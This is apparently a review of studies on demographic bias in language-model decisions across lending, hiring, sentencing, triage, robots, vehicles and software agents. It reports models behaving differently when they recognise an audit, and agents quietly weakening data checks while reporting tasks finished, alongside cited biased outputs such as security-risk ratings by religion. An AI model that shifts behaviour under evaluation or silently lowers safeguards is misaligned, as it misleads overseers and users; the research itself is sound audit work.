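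Bunching changes which applicants are refused. A model that scores only in multiples of five can't take two points off anyone, but it can produce the same average gap by taking five points off 40% of applicants. If the cutoff is 60 and 150 people would otherwise have scored exactly that, about 60 of them will score 55 and the lender will refuse them. An auditor who knows the cutoff should therefore report how many decisions change as well as the average gap.

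### How much a name counts in a candidate's score

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of a name with the effects of everything else in a freelancer's profile. The researchers, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash. They built software developers' profiles from every combination of a list of attributes, so that no two attributes were correlated, and matched each profile with 16 project descriptions. The model rated the chance of hiring for each of the 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale. The researchers then used a linear regression to estimate how many points each attribute was worth, compared with a well-matched European man.

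| Change to the profile | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 |

The two name effects were the smallest and not statistically significant. The weighted sum of attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores, so a large hidden effect of names is unlikely. However, the regression grouped its errors by project and not by name, so the result may depend partly on the names chosen.

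Some small effects also cancel out in the average. An Arabic man whose profile matched the project perfectly scored 0.026 points lower than the equivalent European man. If both men lacked experience, the Arabic man lost 0.071 points less and came out slightly ahead. If both had no reputation on the platform, he lost 0.068 points more and came out 0.094 behind. That gap is tiny compared with the standard deviation of 1.3, but if the model scores in half points, it means that about one such profile in five loses half a point, which could matter at a cutoff.

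### Scores that change with memory

A score can also depend on earlier conversations. Some assistants have a long-term memory, which stores past exchanges and adds relevant ones to later prompts. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with three memory systems over 100 simulated exchanges. In some runs, another model rewrote up to 30% of the user's questions to include a prejudice, for example a complaint about an older colleague who couldn't learn new software. Every 20 exchanges, the assistant scored people from 0 to 100 in matched scenarios, where a higher score meant a better outcome, such as a higher predicted salary. These test questions were not added to the memory.

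Their measure, generalised bias variance, is the standard deviation of the group averages:

$$GBV=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar{s}_k-\bar{s})^2}$$

Here $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score for group $k$, and $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the $K$ group averages. Before any conversation, DeepSeek-V3.1's average scores were 56.2 for Asian, 51.5 for white, 42.3 for Hispanic and 39.0 for Black people, which makes the measure 6.9. The measure was 3.1 for GPT-5 mini, which gave Black people the highest average score and Hispanic people the lowest. Like an unsigned gap, the measure doesn't show which groups benefit.

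When 30% of the questions were prejudiced, DeepSeek's figure, averaged over nine kinds of trait, rose by 5.65 points in 80 exchanges using the memory system Mem0. It rose by 2.31 and 1.72 points with two other memory systems. The figures for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash changed little. The figure for the small model Llama 3.2 3B also changed little, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the model was simply less sensitive to what its memory contained.

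Prejudice about one trait often affected scores for another. When the researchers planted prejudice about a single trait, the gaps for unrelated traits grew in 70% of combinations, compared with about half expected from random drift. For instance, stories about unreliable poor people often led to lower scores for racial minorities. Stories about slow older workers, however, tended to narrow the other gaps.

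Some of the measured gaps are not clearly unfair. In one set of scenarios, GPT-5 mini rated how well people would represent a brand, and it gave very attractive people 87.5 and average-looking people 55.7. The growth of the gaps over time is harder to defend, since the candidates' qualifications stayed the same. An audit that tests only a fresh assistant would miss this growth.

### Months in prison

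Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, asked 16 models to sentence defendants in real Chinese criminal cases. They took 1,100 court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender, the judge's religion or the level of the court. Their 65 kinds of detail, which they call labels, produced 177,100 versions of the cases. For each label they estimated

$$\ln(\text{months}+1)=\gamma+\alpha T+\beta_{\text{case}}+\varepsilon$$

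where $T$ is 1 if the case has the changed detail and 0 if it has the reference one. The term $\beta_{\text{case}}$ absorbs everything particular to a case, so $\alpha$ compares versions of the same case. The logarithm stops a few very long sentences from dominating, and makes $\alpha$ roughly a proportional change. For a female defendant, $\alpha$ was −0.028 in GLM 4, −0.045 in Qwen2.5 72B and +0.055 in GLM 4 Flash. On a sentence of five years, those are reductions of 1.7 and 2.7 months and an increase of 3.4 months.

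| Detail | GLM 4 | GLM 4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | −2.8% | +5.7% |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han | +1.7% | −8.7% |
| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | −5.4% | −11.1% |
| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | +7.3% | +6.4% |
| High court, not a primary court | +7.1% | +2.7% |

For both women and ethnic minorities, the direction of the effect differs between two models from the same developer. Across all the models, women more often received shorter sentences, which matches studies of human judges. The effect of the court may come from the training text, because higher courts hear more serious cases. The effect of the judge's savings has no such explanation, and the savings would be unlikely to appear in a real case file.

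A change of a few percent can matter at a legal threshold. In China, a court can suspend a prison sentence only if it is three years or less, so a 5.7% increase from 36 months to 38 would rule out suspension.

Hu and colleagues tested 96 values across the 65 labels at the 10% significance level, so about 10 would be significant by chance even if the labels had no effect. At temperature 0, the count ranged from 12 in LFM 40B to 39 in Phi 4, and most models had between 22 and 33. The tables are inconsistent about whether these counts refer to values or labels, but chance would produce no more than about 10 in either case. Chance could explain nearly all the significant results for LFM 40B, but only about a quarter of those for Phi 4. In the researchers' binomial test, 14 of 15 models had more significant results than chance would produce. The test assumes that the labels are independent, and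 if they are not, the count could vary more by chance than the test allows for.

It also doesn't show which results are real, or whether they concern identity. In GLM 4 Flash, moving the crime from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. shortened the prison sentence by 2.7%, with a p-value of 0.007. In Qwen2.5 72B, moving it from spring to summer lengthened the prison sentence by 1.9%. These rough placebos suggest that an effect of 2 or 3% may only reflect sensitivity to inserted text. The effects of the defendant's gender in Qwen and GLM 4 Flash are about twice as large as the placebo effects in the same models.

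The number of significant results fell from 39 to 12 for Phi 4 and from 30 to 12 for Qwen2.5 72B when the temperature rose from 0 to 1, probably because noisier answers gave the same tests less power.

The models' sentences also differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, far more than the change any label caused. An error that large is a reason not to use these models for sentencing, whatever their bias. Most of them were small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering, and Hu and colleagues leave newer, larger models to future work.

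### Urgency in the emergency department

Emergency departments in the United States mostly use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment to 5 for the least urgent. A higher number means a longer wait. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) took the symptoms, vital signs and medications of real patients at a Boston hospital, added invented first names, and asked five models to assign a level. It also swapped the gender and the name in 9,346 cases. All the models ran at temperature 0.

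Every model changed its level in at least 9.9% of pairs, well above the 5% that the researchers had allowed for random variation. In a separate condition, meant as a remedy, they removed the name, age and gender. This should make the two versions of a pair identical, so the condition also works as a null test, showing how often levels change by chance. Its results change how the 9.9% figure should be interpreted.

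| Model | Level changed after the swap | Level changed with identity removed | Ratio of changes against women to changes against men | Net share of pairs against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8% |

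DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers at least as often between apparently identical texts as they did when the gender was swapped, so their flip rates are not evidence of gender bias. By contrast, almost all of Gemini's changes disappeared when the text had no names or genders. When Young and Matthews sent Gemini the same 500 cases twice, it changed only 0.4% of its answers.

The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise should harm men and women equally often. DeepSeek's ratio was exactly 1.00 with identity removed, but with names and genders present, the model gave the woman the less urgent level more than twice as often as the man. The last column, calculated from the flip rates and the ratios, shows the share of pairs in which the woman was worse off minus the share in which the man was. By this measure, Nemotron's bias against men is about as large as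 Gemini's bias against women, although Nemotron changed its answers nearly four times as often. For GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral, the confidence intervals are consistent with no bias.

A proper placebo test supports the finding about DeepSeek. Replacing a name with another of the same gender and race changed 9.9% of levels, but the ratio was only 1.02, compared with 1.57 when only the word for the patient's gender changed. The test isn't informative for Gemini, because it used a different hosting service and every kind of edit changed 18 to 19% of levels.

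The bias was strongest for chest pain, where 91 of DeepSeek's changes made the woman's case less urgent and 10 made the man's less urgent. Doctors also take longer to evaluate women with heart attacks, but the models don't simply reproduce that pattern. Among heart attack patients, the gap in death rates between women and men is widest at younger ages, whereas Gemini's ratio rose from 0.91 for patients under 45 to 2.13 for those 65 and over.

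Measures that compare whole groups would have missed all this. The share of patients to whom DeepSeek gave level 1 or 2 differed by only 2.4 percentage points between women and men, within the 5 points the researchers had set as acceptable. At each level, men and women were also about equally likely to be admitted to hospital. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that patients in Bordeaux received a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when presented as female. Young and Matthews contrast their own ratios with this figure, which looks much smaller. But it looks closer to the net shares in the table, so the two studies' results may be more alike than they appear from the ratios.

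#### Poverty, language and race

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested models that a hospital can run on its own computers. They added one line, such as "Requires interpreter at triage", to each of 352 real cases of child patients, and compared the triage levels the models set with and without the line. The prompt told the models to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and similar facts.

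The extra lines changed 16% of levels in Qwen2.5-7B and 41% in both the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and MedGemma 27B, a model trained on medical material. Neither size nor medical training made the levels more stable. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained further on triage cases, only 5% of levels changed. This version still responded to relevant information, because it rated every case as more urgent when the extra line stated that the child was having a seizure on arrival.

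Part of the 16% comes from adding any line at all, so it is more useful to compare opposite lines. Qwen2.5-7B rated 18.2% of cases less urgent and 0.6% more urgent when a line stated that the family had stable housing. It rated 15.6% more urgent when the line stated that they were homeless or had unstable housing. The line about an interpreter also led to more urgent ratings than a line stating that the patient spoke English. Race had less effect, with "White" changing 15.9% of urgency levels and "Non-Hispanic Black" changing 19.0%.

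The model gave faster care to poorer children and those who didn't speak English. This makes other patients wait longer, and the model was instructed not to consider poverty or language. A doctor might still defend it as caution, because such families may find it harder to describe symptoms or to come back if the child gets worse. Results vary between studies. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a triage audit in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not.

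### Loan interest rates

The evidence on interest rates shows a clearer disadvantage. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race, either stating it directly or signalling it through names and locations. Several generations of models recommended higher rates and more refusals for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and the gaps were largest on riskier loans.

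Digital Insurance's *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reports that, with GPT-4, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 30 points higher than a white applicant's to get the same interest rate, and about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. A 120-point difference is large, since American credit scores run from 300 to 850. But each figure is the racial gap in interest rates or approvals divided by the effect of one extra credit point, so it can be large either because race matters a great deal or because the model gives credit scores little weight.

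Bowen and colleagues found that a simple instruction reduced the gaps, but such instructions didn't help consistently in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), a mortgage audit of four open models. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) added irrelevant text to 100,000 policies to test whether it changed the predicted number of claims, but this is explicitly not a study of demographic fairness.

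### Why audits disagree about who benefits

Other audits find that models favour the groups that usually suffer discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that Claude 2 often favoured women and non-white people in hypothetical decisions. Gaebler and colleagues found a slight bias in the same direction in hiring, and so did Karvonen and Marks in 2025. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend* (2026), seven models slightly favoured doctors whose names suggested they were women or from a minority.

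Findings disagree partly because the tasks differ. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) asked seven models from 2023 and 2024 three separate questions about the same 120 résumés. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they usually rated her as better qualified. All but GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average, but the overall gap was under three cents on the dollar. Testing only hiring or only pay would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which gender most of these models favour.

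The form of the question may also matter. In a benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran got results in the same direction when they reused the benchmark's materials, but found no reversal in hiring, lending or medical triage. Hoffmann and colleagues, however, found that Gemini relied more on names and education when ranking freelancers than when scoring them. The task can't be the whole explanation, because the five triage models answered the same question about the same patients and still differed in the direction of their bias.

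Karvonen and Marks suggest that gaps depend on how realistic the context is. When they added details such as a company's name and a description of its culture to hiring prompts, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Other evidence suggests that gaps depend on how clearly the facts settle the decision. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested 11 models in English and Chinese. Religious appearance, gender and race affected the priority of a call when its severity was ambiguous, but these effects largely disappeared when the call made the priority clear. The larger racial gaps on risky mortgages fit the same pattern, as does the effect of a numeric anchor on prices. Knowing how clear the decision is helps to predict when a gap will appear, but not which group it will favour.

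Newer models might be less biased. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 recent models forced choices in ten fields, including lending and sentencing. Swapping names or other signs of identity changed 2.2% of decisions on average, fewer than the 5% that changed after trivial edits to punctuation or wording. Swapping a prestigious source for an ordinary one changed 5.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 changed none of its 100 decisions when signs of identity were swapped, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of 3%. Forced choices also miss small shifts in a number. When Nair and colleagues asked the later Claude Opus 4.7 for salaries and prices, it still ranked Indian identities in a fairly stable order. Hu and colleagues found no relation between a model's release date and its bias in sentencing.

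Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low rate to training against explicit bias, while Gerszberg and colleagues suspect that models overcompensate when a question looks like a test of discrimination. Neither study compared a model before and after such training, but experiments with instructions to be fair offer indirect evidence of overcompensation. When Young and Matthews told the triage models to disregard demographics, GPT-4.1 Nano's ratio went from 1.11, a slight bias against women, to 0.80, a bias against men. Ma and colleagues found that a general warning about bias often led models to overcompensate for marginalised groups, which widened the gaps again. But the same kind of instruction left DeepSeek's triage ratio almost unchanged, at 2.12.

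Models may also notice that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran report that models recognised an obvious audit nearly every time. When two applications differed only in one detail, the models declared a tie whether that detail was race or a hobby, so the ties are not evidence of special caution about race.

A direct test would ask one model the same hiring, pay and triage questions, with the same names, before and after its fairness training. If the training causes the reversal, its effect should be largest in hiring, where discrimination is a familiar subject, and smaller for triage levels and interest rates.

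## Experiments on robots: distance, trust and priority

If a language model classes a visitor as high risk, a patrol robot could start following that person without a guard ever seeing the classification. Azeem and colleagues tested outputs of this kind by applying SayCan's decision rule to descriptions of people.

Azeem and colleagues wrote 16 prompts in a robot's voice, each of which breaks off before the answer. In nine of them, the robot assigns something to one person, such as a degree of trust or a facial expression. In the other seven, it picks one of two people, for instance when it needs help with a heavy box. They filled in each prompt with nearly 80 labels for a person's gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. Most of the tasks extend published robotics research, including a study of drone rescue that considered priority by age and ethnicity. They warn that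 some tasks, such as judging security risk from a person's identity, are wrong whatever the model answers.

For each prompt, the researchers read the probability that GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Mistral 7B gave to each option. A robot following the rule would take the most probable option. The table shows which labels led to the answer that the researchers counted as harmful.

| Answer | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
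|---|---|---|
| Prefers the robot FAR away | autistic | atheist, Jewish |
| LOW trust | gypsy, blind, mute, paralysed | Black, Brown, African American, ten nationalities, nonspeaking, mute, man, adult |
| HIGH security risk (probability about 0.5 or more) | Iraqi | trans woman, six ethnic labels including Black and Arab, six national or regional labels including Palestinian and Nigerian, Muslim, Jewish, deaf, ADHD |
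| LOW rescue priority | white, atheist, "normal", able-bodied, cisgender man, cisgender woman | white, man, woman, cisgender man, gender neutral, American, Australian, North American, Indian, Kenyan, Buddhist, able-bodied |

The distances are answers to a prompt about what the person would prefer. A separate prompt covered the distance the robot itself would keep. GPT-3.5's guess might be right for some autistic people, although a robot could ask them. Mistral's guess about Jewish people is hard to defend in this way. People who saw the robot stand farther from them than from others could reasonably feel insulted.

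With three options, the most likely answer can have little more than a third of the probability. Mistral gave LOW trust a probability of about 0.35 for almost every label, so the groups it rated lowest may differ from the rest by only a percentage point or two. A robot that takes the most likely option would still put those groups in a lower category. GPT-3.5's probabilities were much less evenly split, with more than 0.7 on LOW trust for a person described as mute or as a gypsy.

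When rating security risk, GPT-3.5 almost never answered HIGH. Mistral gave HIGH an average probability of about 0.4, which would make it poorly suited to security work even if it treated every group alike. For people described as Palestinian, Muslim or Middle-Eastern, the probability was at least 0.7.

The rescue results tilt the other way, against socially dominant groups, though less clearly in Mistral, which also gave low priority to Indians and Kenyans. Disasters hit excluded groups harder, which may justify sending more help to certain districts. It is a weaker reason for ranking two people trapped in the same building, because their group labels don't show who is hurt.

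When GPT-3.5 had to choose between two people, it nearly always asked the nondisabled person to carry the box, whatever the other person's disability. It showed a similar preference when choosing someone to cook dinner, though deafness, for example, doesn't prevent people from cooking. But when it had to decide whom to help first in a hotel lobby, it chose disabled guests.

### What the uniformity score hides

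Azeem and colleagues summarised each task with a uniformity score. If $h_k$ is the probability of a harmful answer for label $k$, the first step is to rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$q_k=\frac{h_k}{\sum_j h_j}$$

A model that treats all $K$ labels alike gives each of them a share $u_k=1/K$. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far the actual shares are from these equal ones, by comparing both with their midpoint $m_k=(q_k+u_k)/2$:

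$$d_{JS}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k u_k\log_2\frac{u_k}{m_k}}$$

The score is $100\,(1-d_{JS})$, so 100% means that harmful answers fall equally on every label. GPT-3.5 scored 20% or less on several tasks. Mistral never scored below 61% and usually scored at least 80%. The researchers call it less biased in this sense.

But a model can score near 80% and still treat groups very differently. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer is 0.1 for three labels and 0.3 for a fourth. The model is three times as likely to give a harmful answer for the fourth label, yet its uniformity is 78%. Because the probabilities are rescaled, the score would also be 78% if they were 0.001 and 0.003. This explains how Mistral could score 93% for security risk by ethnicity while often favouring HIGH, and GPT-3.5 could score 20% or less by nationality while hardly ever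 favouring it.

The lowest possible score also depends on the number of labels. A model that harms only one group scores about 14% with nine gender labels and about 5% with thirty nationalities, so scores for different traits can't be compared directly. An auditor would do better to report the harmful probabilities themselves, or at least the highest and lowest.

### Categories and metres

The experiment used no physical robot, and none of the answers was a length. The researchers read the probabilities directly, which removed the sampling noise, but they tried only one wording of each prompt, and there are signs that wording mattered. In the hotel task, GPT-3.5's answers favored helping a white guest over an "African American" one, but a "Black" guest over a white one. Testing a few paraphrases of each prompt and a placebo label, such as "a person in a blue coat", would have shown how much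 of each result was due to identity.

Both models are also several generations old. OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3.5 version, so nobody can repeat that half of the study.

The three distance options are a more basic limit. A newer robot's model might write the distance in metres, while an auditor counts anything from 1 to 2 metres as MODERATE. If the robot always stands 1.2 metres from Christian visitors and 1.5 metres from Jewish ones, the auditor records MODERATE every time and finds no gap, however large the sample. The actual gap is 0.3 metres, or 22% of the midpoint. If the distances instead varied around those values with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the standardised gap would be 1, and about 16 draws per group would be enough to detect it reliably from the distances in metres.

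Categories can also exaggerate small differences. Distances of 1.99 and 2.01 metres would count as MODERATE and FAR, although no visitor would notice a difference of two centimetres. Reading the option probabilities helps a little, because the probability of FAR can rise before FAR becomes the most likely option, but it doesn't show what distance the model would write. Categories are still the right unit for a robot that chooses from a fixed list and moves to a preset distance.

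A difference of 0.3 metres may not matter to people. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of robots in transit spaces, notes that no distance is universally right, because preferences may vary with the situation, culture and personality. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for robots that move among people, recorded the share of time that robots using different navigation algorithms spent in each zone around a person. In tight spaces, robots using one family of controllers spent much of their time in the closest zone, but people often rated those controllers among the best. An auditor therefore can't assume that the group with the larger distance is worse off, and should ask people from both groups how the robot's behaviour felt.

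### How robots care, and whom they help first

*Encoding Inequity* (Korpan, 2025) studies descriptions of robots rather than settings. Korpan told ChatGPT-4o that it was a caregiving robot for a certain kind of person, and asked for its characteristics, its responsibilities and a typical scenario. The 138 labels for these people ranged from nationalities to medical conditions. Descriptions for disabled people were less positive in tone, with an average sentiment score of 0.125, against 0.153 for both the age labels and the racial and national ones. Sentences were shorter for age and disability labels, at about 17 words against 19 for the other labels.

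It is hard to tell from these results how a robot would treat people. A sentiment score may fall just because a text mentions pain, which a care robot should take into account. The descriptions don't include settings such as how fast a robot lifts a patient, so they can't show whether disabled people would get worse care. They do suggest testing whether a model that describes its role differently for different people also chooses different settings for them.

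*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tested whom a robot governed by a language model would help first. In its nine scenarios, the robot must choose between many people and few, a younger person and an older one, or someone of higher status and someone of lower status. For example, a chief executive and a homeless patient both need the same rehabilitation session. Four models answered each scenario in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish under four styles of prompt, 100 times for each combination of language and style, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

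As a benchmark, Ng and Kasneci used the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. On average, people in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico all preferred to spare the many, the young and the high-status, but to different degrees. The audit checked whether the models reproduced those differences. For every pair of countries, it asked whether the one with the stronger human preference also got the stronger preference from the model:

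$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs, including ties}}$$

Overall $\tau$ was 0.086, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The best model, Mistral Large, reached 0.315. Adding examples of local attitudes to the prompt raised the overall figure to 0.319, but asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to −0.079.

A low $\tau$ isn't evidence of discrimination, since a robot that matched local opinion perfectly would put younger people ahead of older ones and celebrities ahead of ordinary travellers. Ng and Kasneci say they don't treat the benchmark as a moral target. The large differences between models are more worrying. On questions about status asked in English, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so 90% of the time, so a hospital that switched suppliers could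 reverse its priorities without noticing.

The results for age are less clear. In Chinese, the models mostly helped a distressed child before a grandparent, but gave a welfare appointment to an older adult before a younger one. The older adult in that scenario has chronic needs and the younger one is unemployed, so the models may have been responding to need. Each combination of dilemma and setting had only one scenario, so we can't separate the effect of age from that of need.

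Another weakness is that the options always appeared in the same order, with the many, the young and the high-status first. Ng and Kasneci checked for a position effect by subtracting 5 or 10 percentage points from every result, but a uniform subtraction barely affects the order of the countries and would not reveal a position effect that was stronger in one language than in another. Azeem and colleagues handled this better in their two-person tasks by running both orders and averaging the results.

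### Whether a car stops

The study that comes closest to testing movement is about cars. A US field study had found that Black pedestrians waited about 32% longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would also treat pedestrians unequally. They turned street images into 3,157 written scenes of a pedestrian about to cross, added a description of the pedestrian, and had four models decide whether to stop.

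Three of the models stopped nearly every time, but Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender and for 61% when it called them female. Part of that drop may come from adding any detail at all, since the experiment had no placebo description to rule this out. However, Qwen-3 also treated women and men significantly differently from each other, which a placebo effect wouldn't explain.

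All four models stopped less often for a "paralysed" pedestrian. Qwen-3 stopped only 10% of the time. Llama 3.1 stopped 95% of the time, compared with at least 99.6% for its other disability labels. The label may have confused the models, since the scene describes someone setting off across the road, but stopping is still the safe response when a description is confusing.

For models that take images as input, Yoldas and colleagues couldn't change only the pedestrian, so they selected images that the model itself classified as showing a pedestrian who wanted to cross and a car that had to stop. They then prompted it separately for whether to stop and what kind of person the image showed. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classified as fair-skinned and for none of those it classified as dark-skinned. This is weaker evidence than a matched pair, because the images may also differ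 in lighting or traffic. The stop rates are also very low for scenes the model had already classified as requiring a stop, so it would be unsafe to let it drive even if it were unbiased.

A yes-or-no answer misses late or harsh braking. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) simulates a car whose braking distances depend on a pedestrian's apparent age. One model describes the camera image, and another infers whether the pedestrian will give way and whether they are a child, an adult or a senior. Ordinary code then multiplies the braking distances by 1.4 for children and 1.2 for seniors. If the pedestrian isn't giving way, the rule prescribes moderate braking for an adult 10 metres ahead and heavy braking for a child or a senior at the same distance.

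Pu and colleagues report that this reduced dangerous encounters by 60% for children and 54.5% for seniors, compared with treating everyone alike. Few would object to the extra margin, but its benefit depends on the models estimating age correctly. The system starts braking hard at 11.2 metres for a senior, but at 9.4 metres if it misclassifies the person as a younger adult. An auditor could therefore look for unequal protection by checking whether the system gets age wrong more often for some ethnic groups than for others.

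### The missing tests of speed, force and waiting time

Searches of recent preprints found no study that varies identity cues and measures a robot's or vehicle's speed, force, waiting time or following distance, though one may exist elsewhere. The gap includes models that output motion directly instead of choosing words. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) tests one such model, π0, along with other robot agents, but it varies object colour and camera position, not the people nearby.

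Such quantities can be measured. *Look Further* (2026) tested a delivery robot that moved aside for oncoming people in a hallway when they were more than eight metres away, and found that this improved how people perceived its motion. An auditor could use a model to control a similar robot and check whether it moves aside equally early for everyone. Waiting time would be just as easy to log. Force may soon matter as well, since *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) cites a feasibility study on using a language model to adjust a humanoid's parameters for physical care.

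Matched pairs are hard to make with real people, because two people differ in height, gait and clothing as well as in race or gender. A fair comparison therefore needs either many people in each group or a simulator that can change one trait at a time.

Such tests should also measure individuals, as speech rate shows. In *Industry case studies of adapting TTS for smooth interactions* (2026), operators slowed a robot's speech to 80% of its normal speed for older adults and disabled people. Preferences varied widely even within one group of users, and the paper concludes that people need to control the speed themselves. It also reports that slower speech helped second-language speakers somewhat but could annoy them. A model that slowed its speech for everyone over 70 would suit some of them but patronise others.

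### Whether identity reaches the controller

One objection to every experiment with identity labels is that the biases it measures can't affect anybody if engineers keep identity out of the prompt, since a robot needs to be told where a person is and how fast they are walking, not whether they are Jewish. The driving results offer some support for this, because the models tended to stop more often when the text didn't describe the pedestrian's identity.

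Information about a person's identity can reach a model in several ways. Some designers include it deliberately. *Enhancing LLM-Based Human-Robot Interaction with Nuances for Diversity Awareness* (2024), for example, describes a robot whose prompts include information about the user. People also mention identity in conversation. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a restaurant worker who asks a robot to take the order of "the Chinese customer". A speaker's voice can also reveal it, and *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tests speech models instructed to adapt to the demographic traits conveyed by a speaker's voice.

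A model describing camera images can mention people's identity even when nobody asks for it. When Yoldas and colleagues had a model describe 3,346 street images, they told it not to use other words for pedestrians, but it still mentioned gender 258 times, about once in every 13 images. The researchers deleted these mentions by hand. A car on the road would have to filter them automatically, and a filter that removed every personal detail would also delete "wheelchair user", which might be the reason to wait longer at a crossing.

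Even a filter that catches every word for identity can fail, because identity may already have changed something else in the description. In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) rendered the same movement in the same setting and changed only the actor's skin tone. The model recognised a cartwheel when the actor had light skin, but labelled the movement capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the actor had dark skin. Neither label names a race, so both would pass the filter. A patrol robot that received "martial art" instead of "cartwheel" might well keep a greater distance.

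A model that turns camera images directly into motion has no text to filter. Engineers could blur the person in the image, but that would also hide the posture and gaze that help predict where someone will step. An auditor could test such a model by feeding it renderings like those of Băltărețu and colleagues, in which only the skin tone changes, and measuring how close the robot comes to the person and how fast it moves.

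## Experiments on software agents: timeouts, retries and other tool settings

Hardly anyone sees the settings that a software agent chooses, whereas people can see how far away a robot stands. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to merge a supplier's new price list into the live catalogue. The agent calls a merging program and has to choose a quick, standard or comprehensive check of the data. The call succeeds with any of the three, and the agent reports that it has finished. If the check misses a wrong price, the manager will probably blame the supplier. Similarly, a customer whose requests fail because of a short timeout sees only what looks like a slow server.

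The reason for a bad setting is also hard to see because it may lie in the agent's long-term memory. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) notes that users often don't edit such memories or know how much the system has stored. Agents seldom ask about a setting either. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let seven models reply in ordinary text before calling a tool. Six asked for clarification in at most 11% of cases, and the seventh, Kimi K2.5, asked in 32%.

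### How private habits change settings at work

The main experiment by Dabas and colleagues tested whether memories of a user's private life change the settings an agent chooses for a professional task, an effect they call tool-drift. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user, a catalogue manager called Marcus, takes three-minute showers and skims novels. The task is a large merge a few days before a sale. It calls for the most thorough check, and neither habit is relevant to it.

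The benchmark's 105 scenarios cover five habits (impatience, thrift, minimalism, comfort with risk and self-reliance) in seven fields, from healthcare to marketing. Each scenario has three conditions. In the first, the agent knows only the user's name and job. In the second, it also has five or six neutral memories, for instance that Marcus drinks his coffee black. In the third, it has memories that express the habit. The neutral memories match the habit memories in length and style, so they work as a placebo.

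For each scenario, the researchers listed the critical settings $P^*$ and ranked the possible values from worst to best. They made five calls per condition, compared each with a call from the no-memory condition, and counted the settings $D_c$ that had become worse:

$$r_c=\frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|},\qquad \Delta=r_{\text{habit}}-r_{\text{neutral}}$$

In one of Marcus's calls, the habit memories lowered the data check from comprehensive to quick and the duplicate search from deep to fuzzy, but the agent still made a backup. Two of the three critical settings got worse, so $r$ is 2/3.

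| Model | Settings made worse, neutral memories | Settings made worse, habit memories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 41% |
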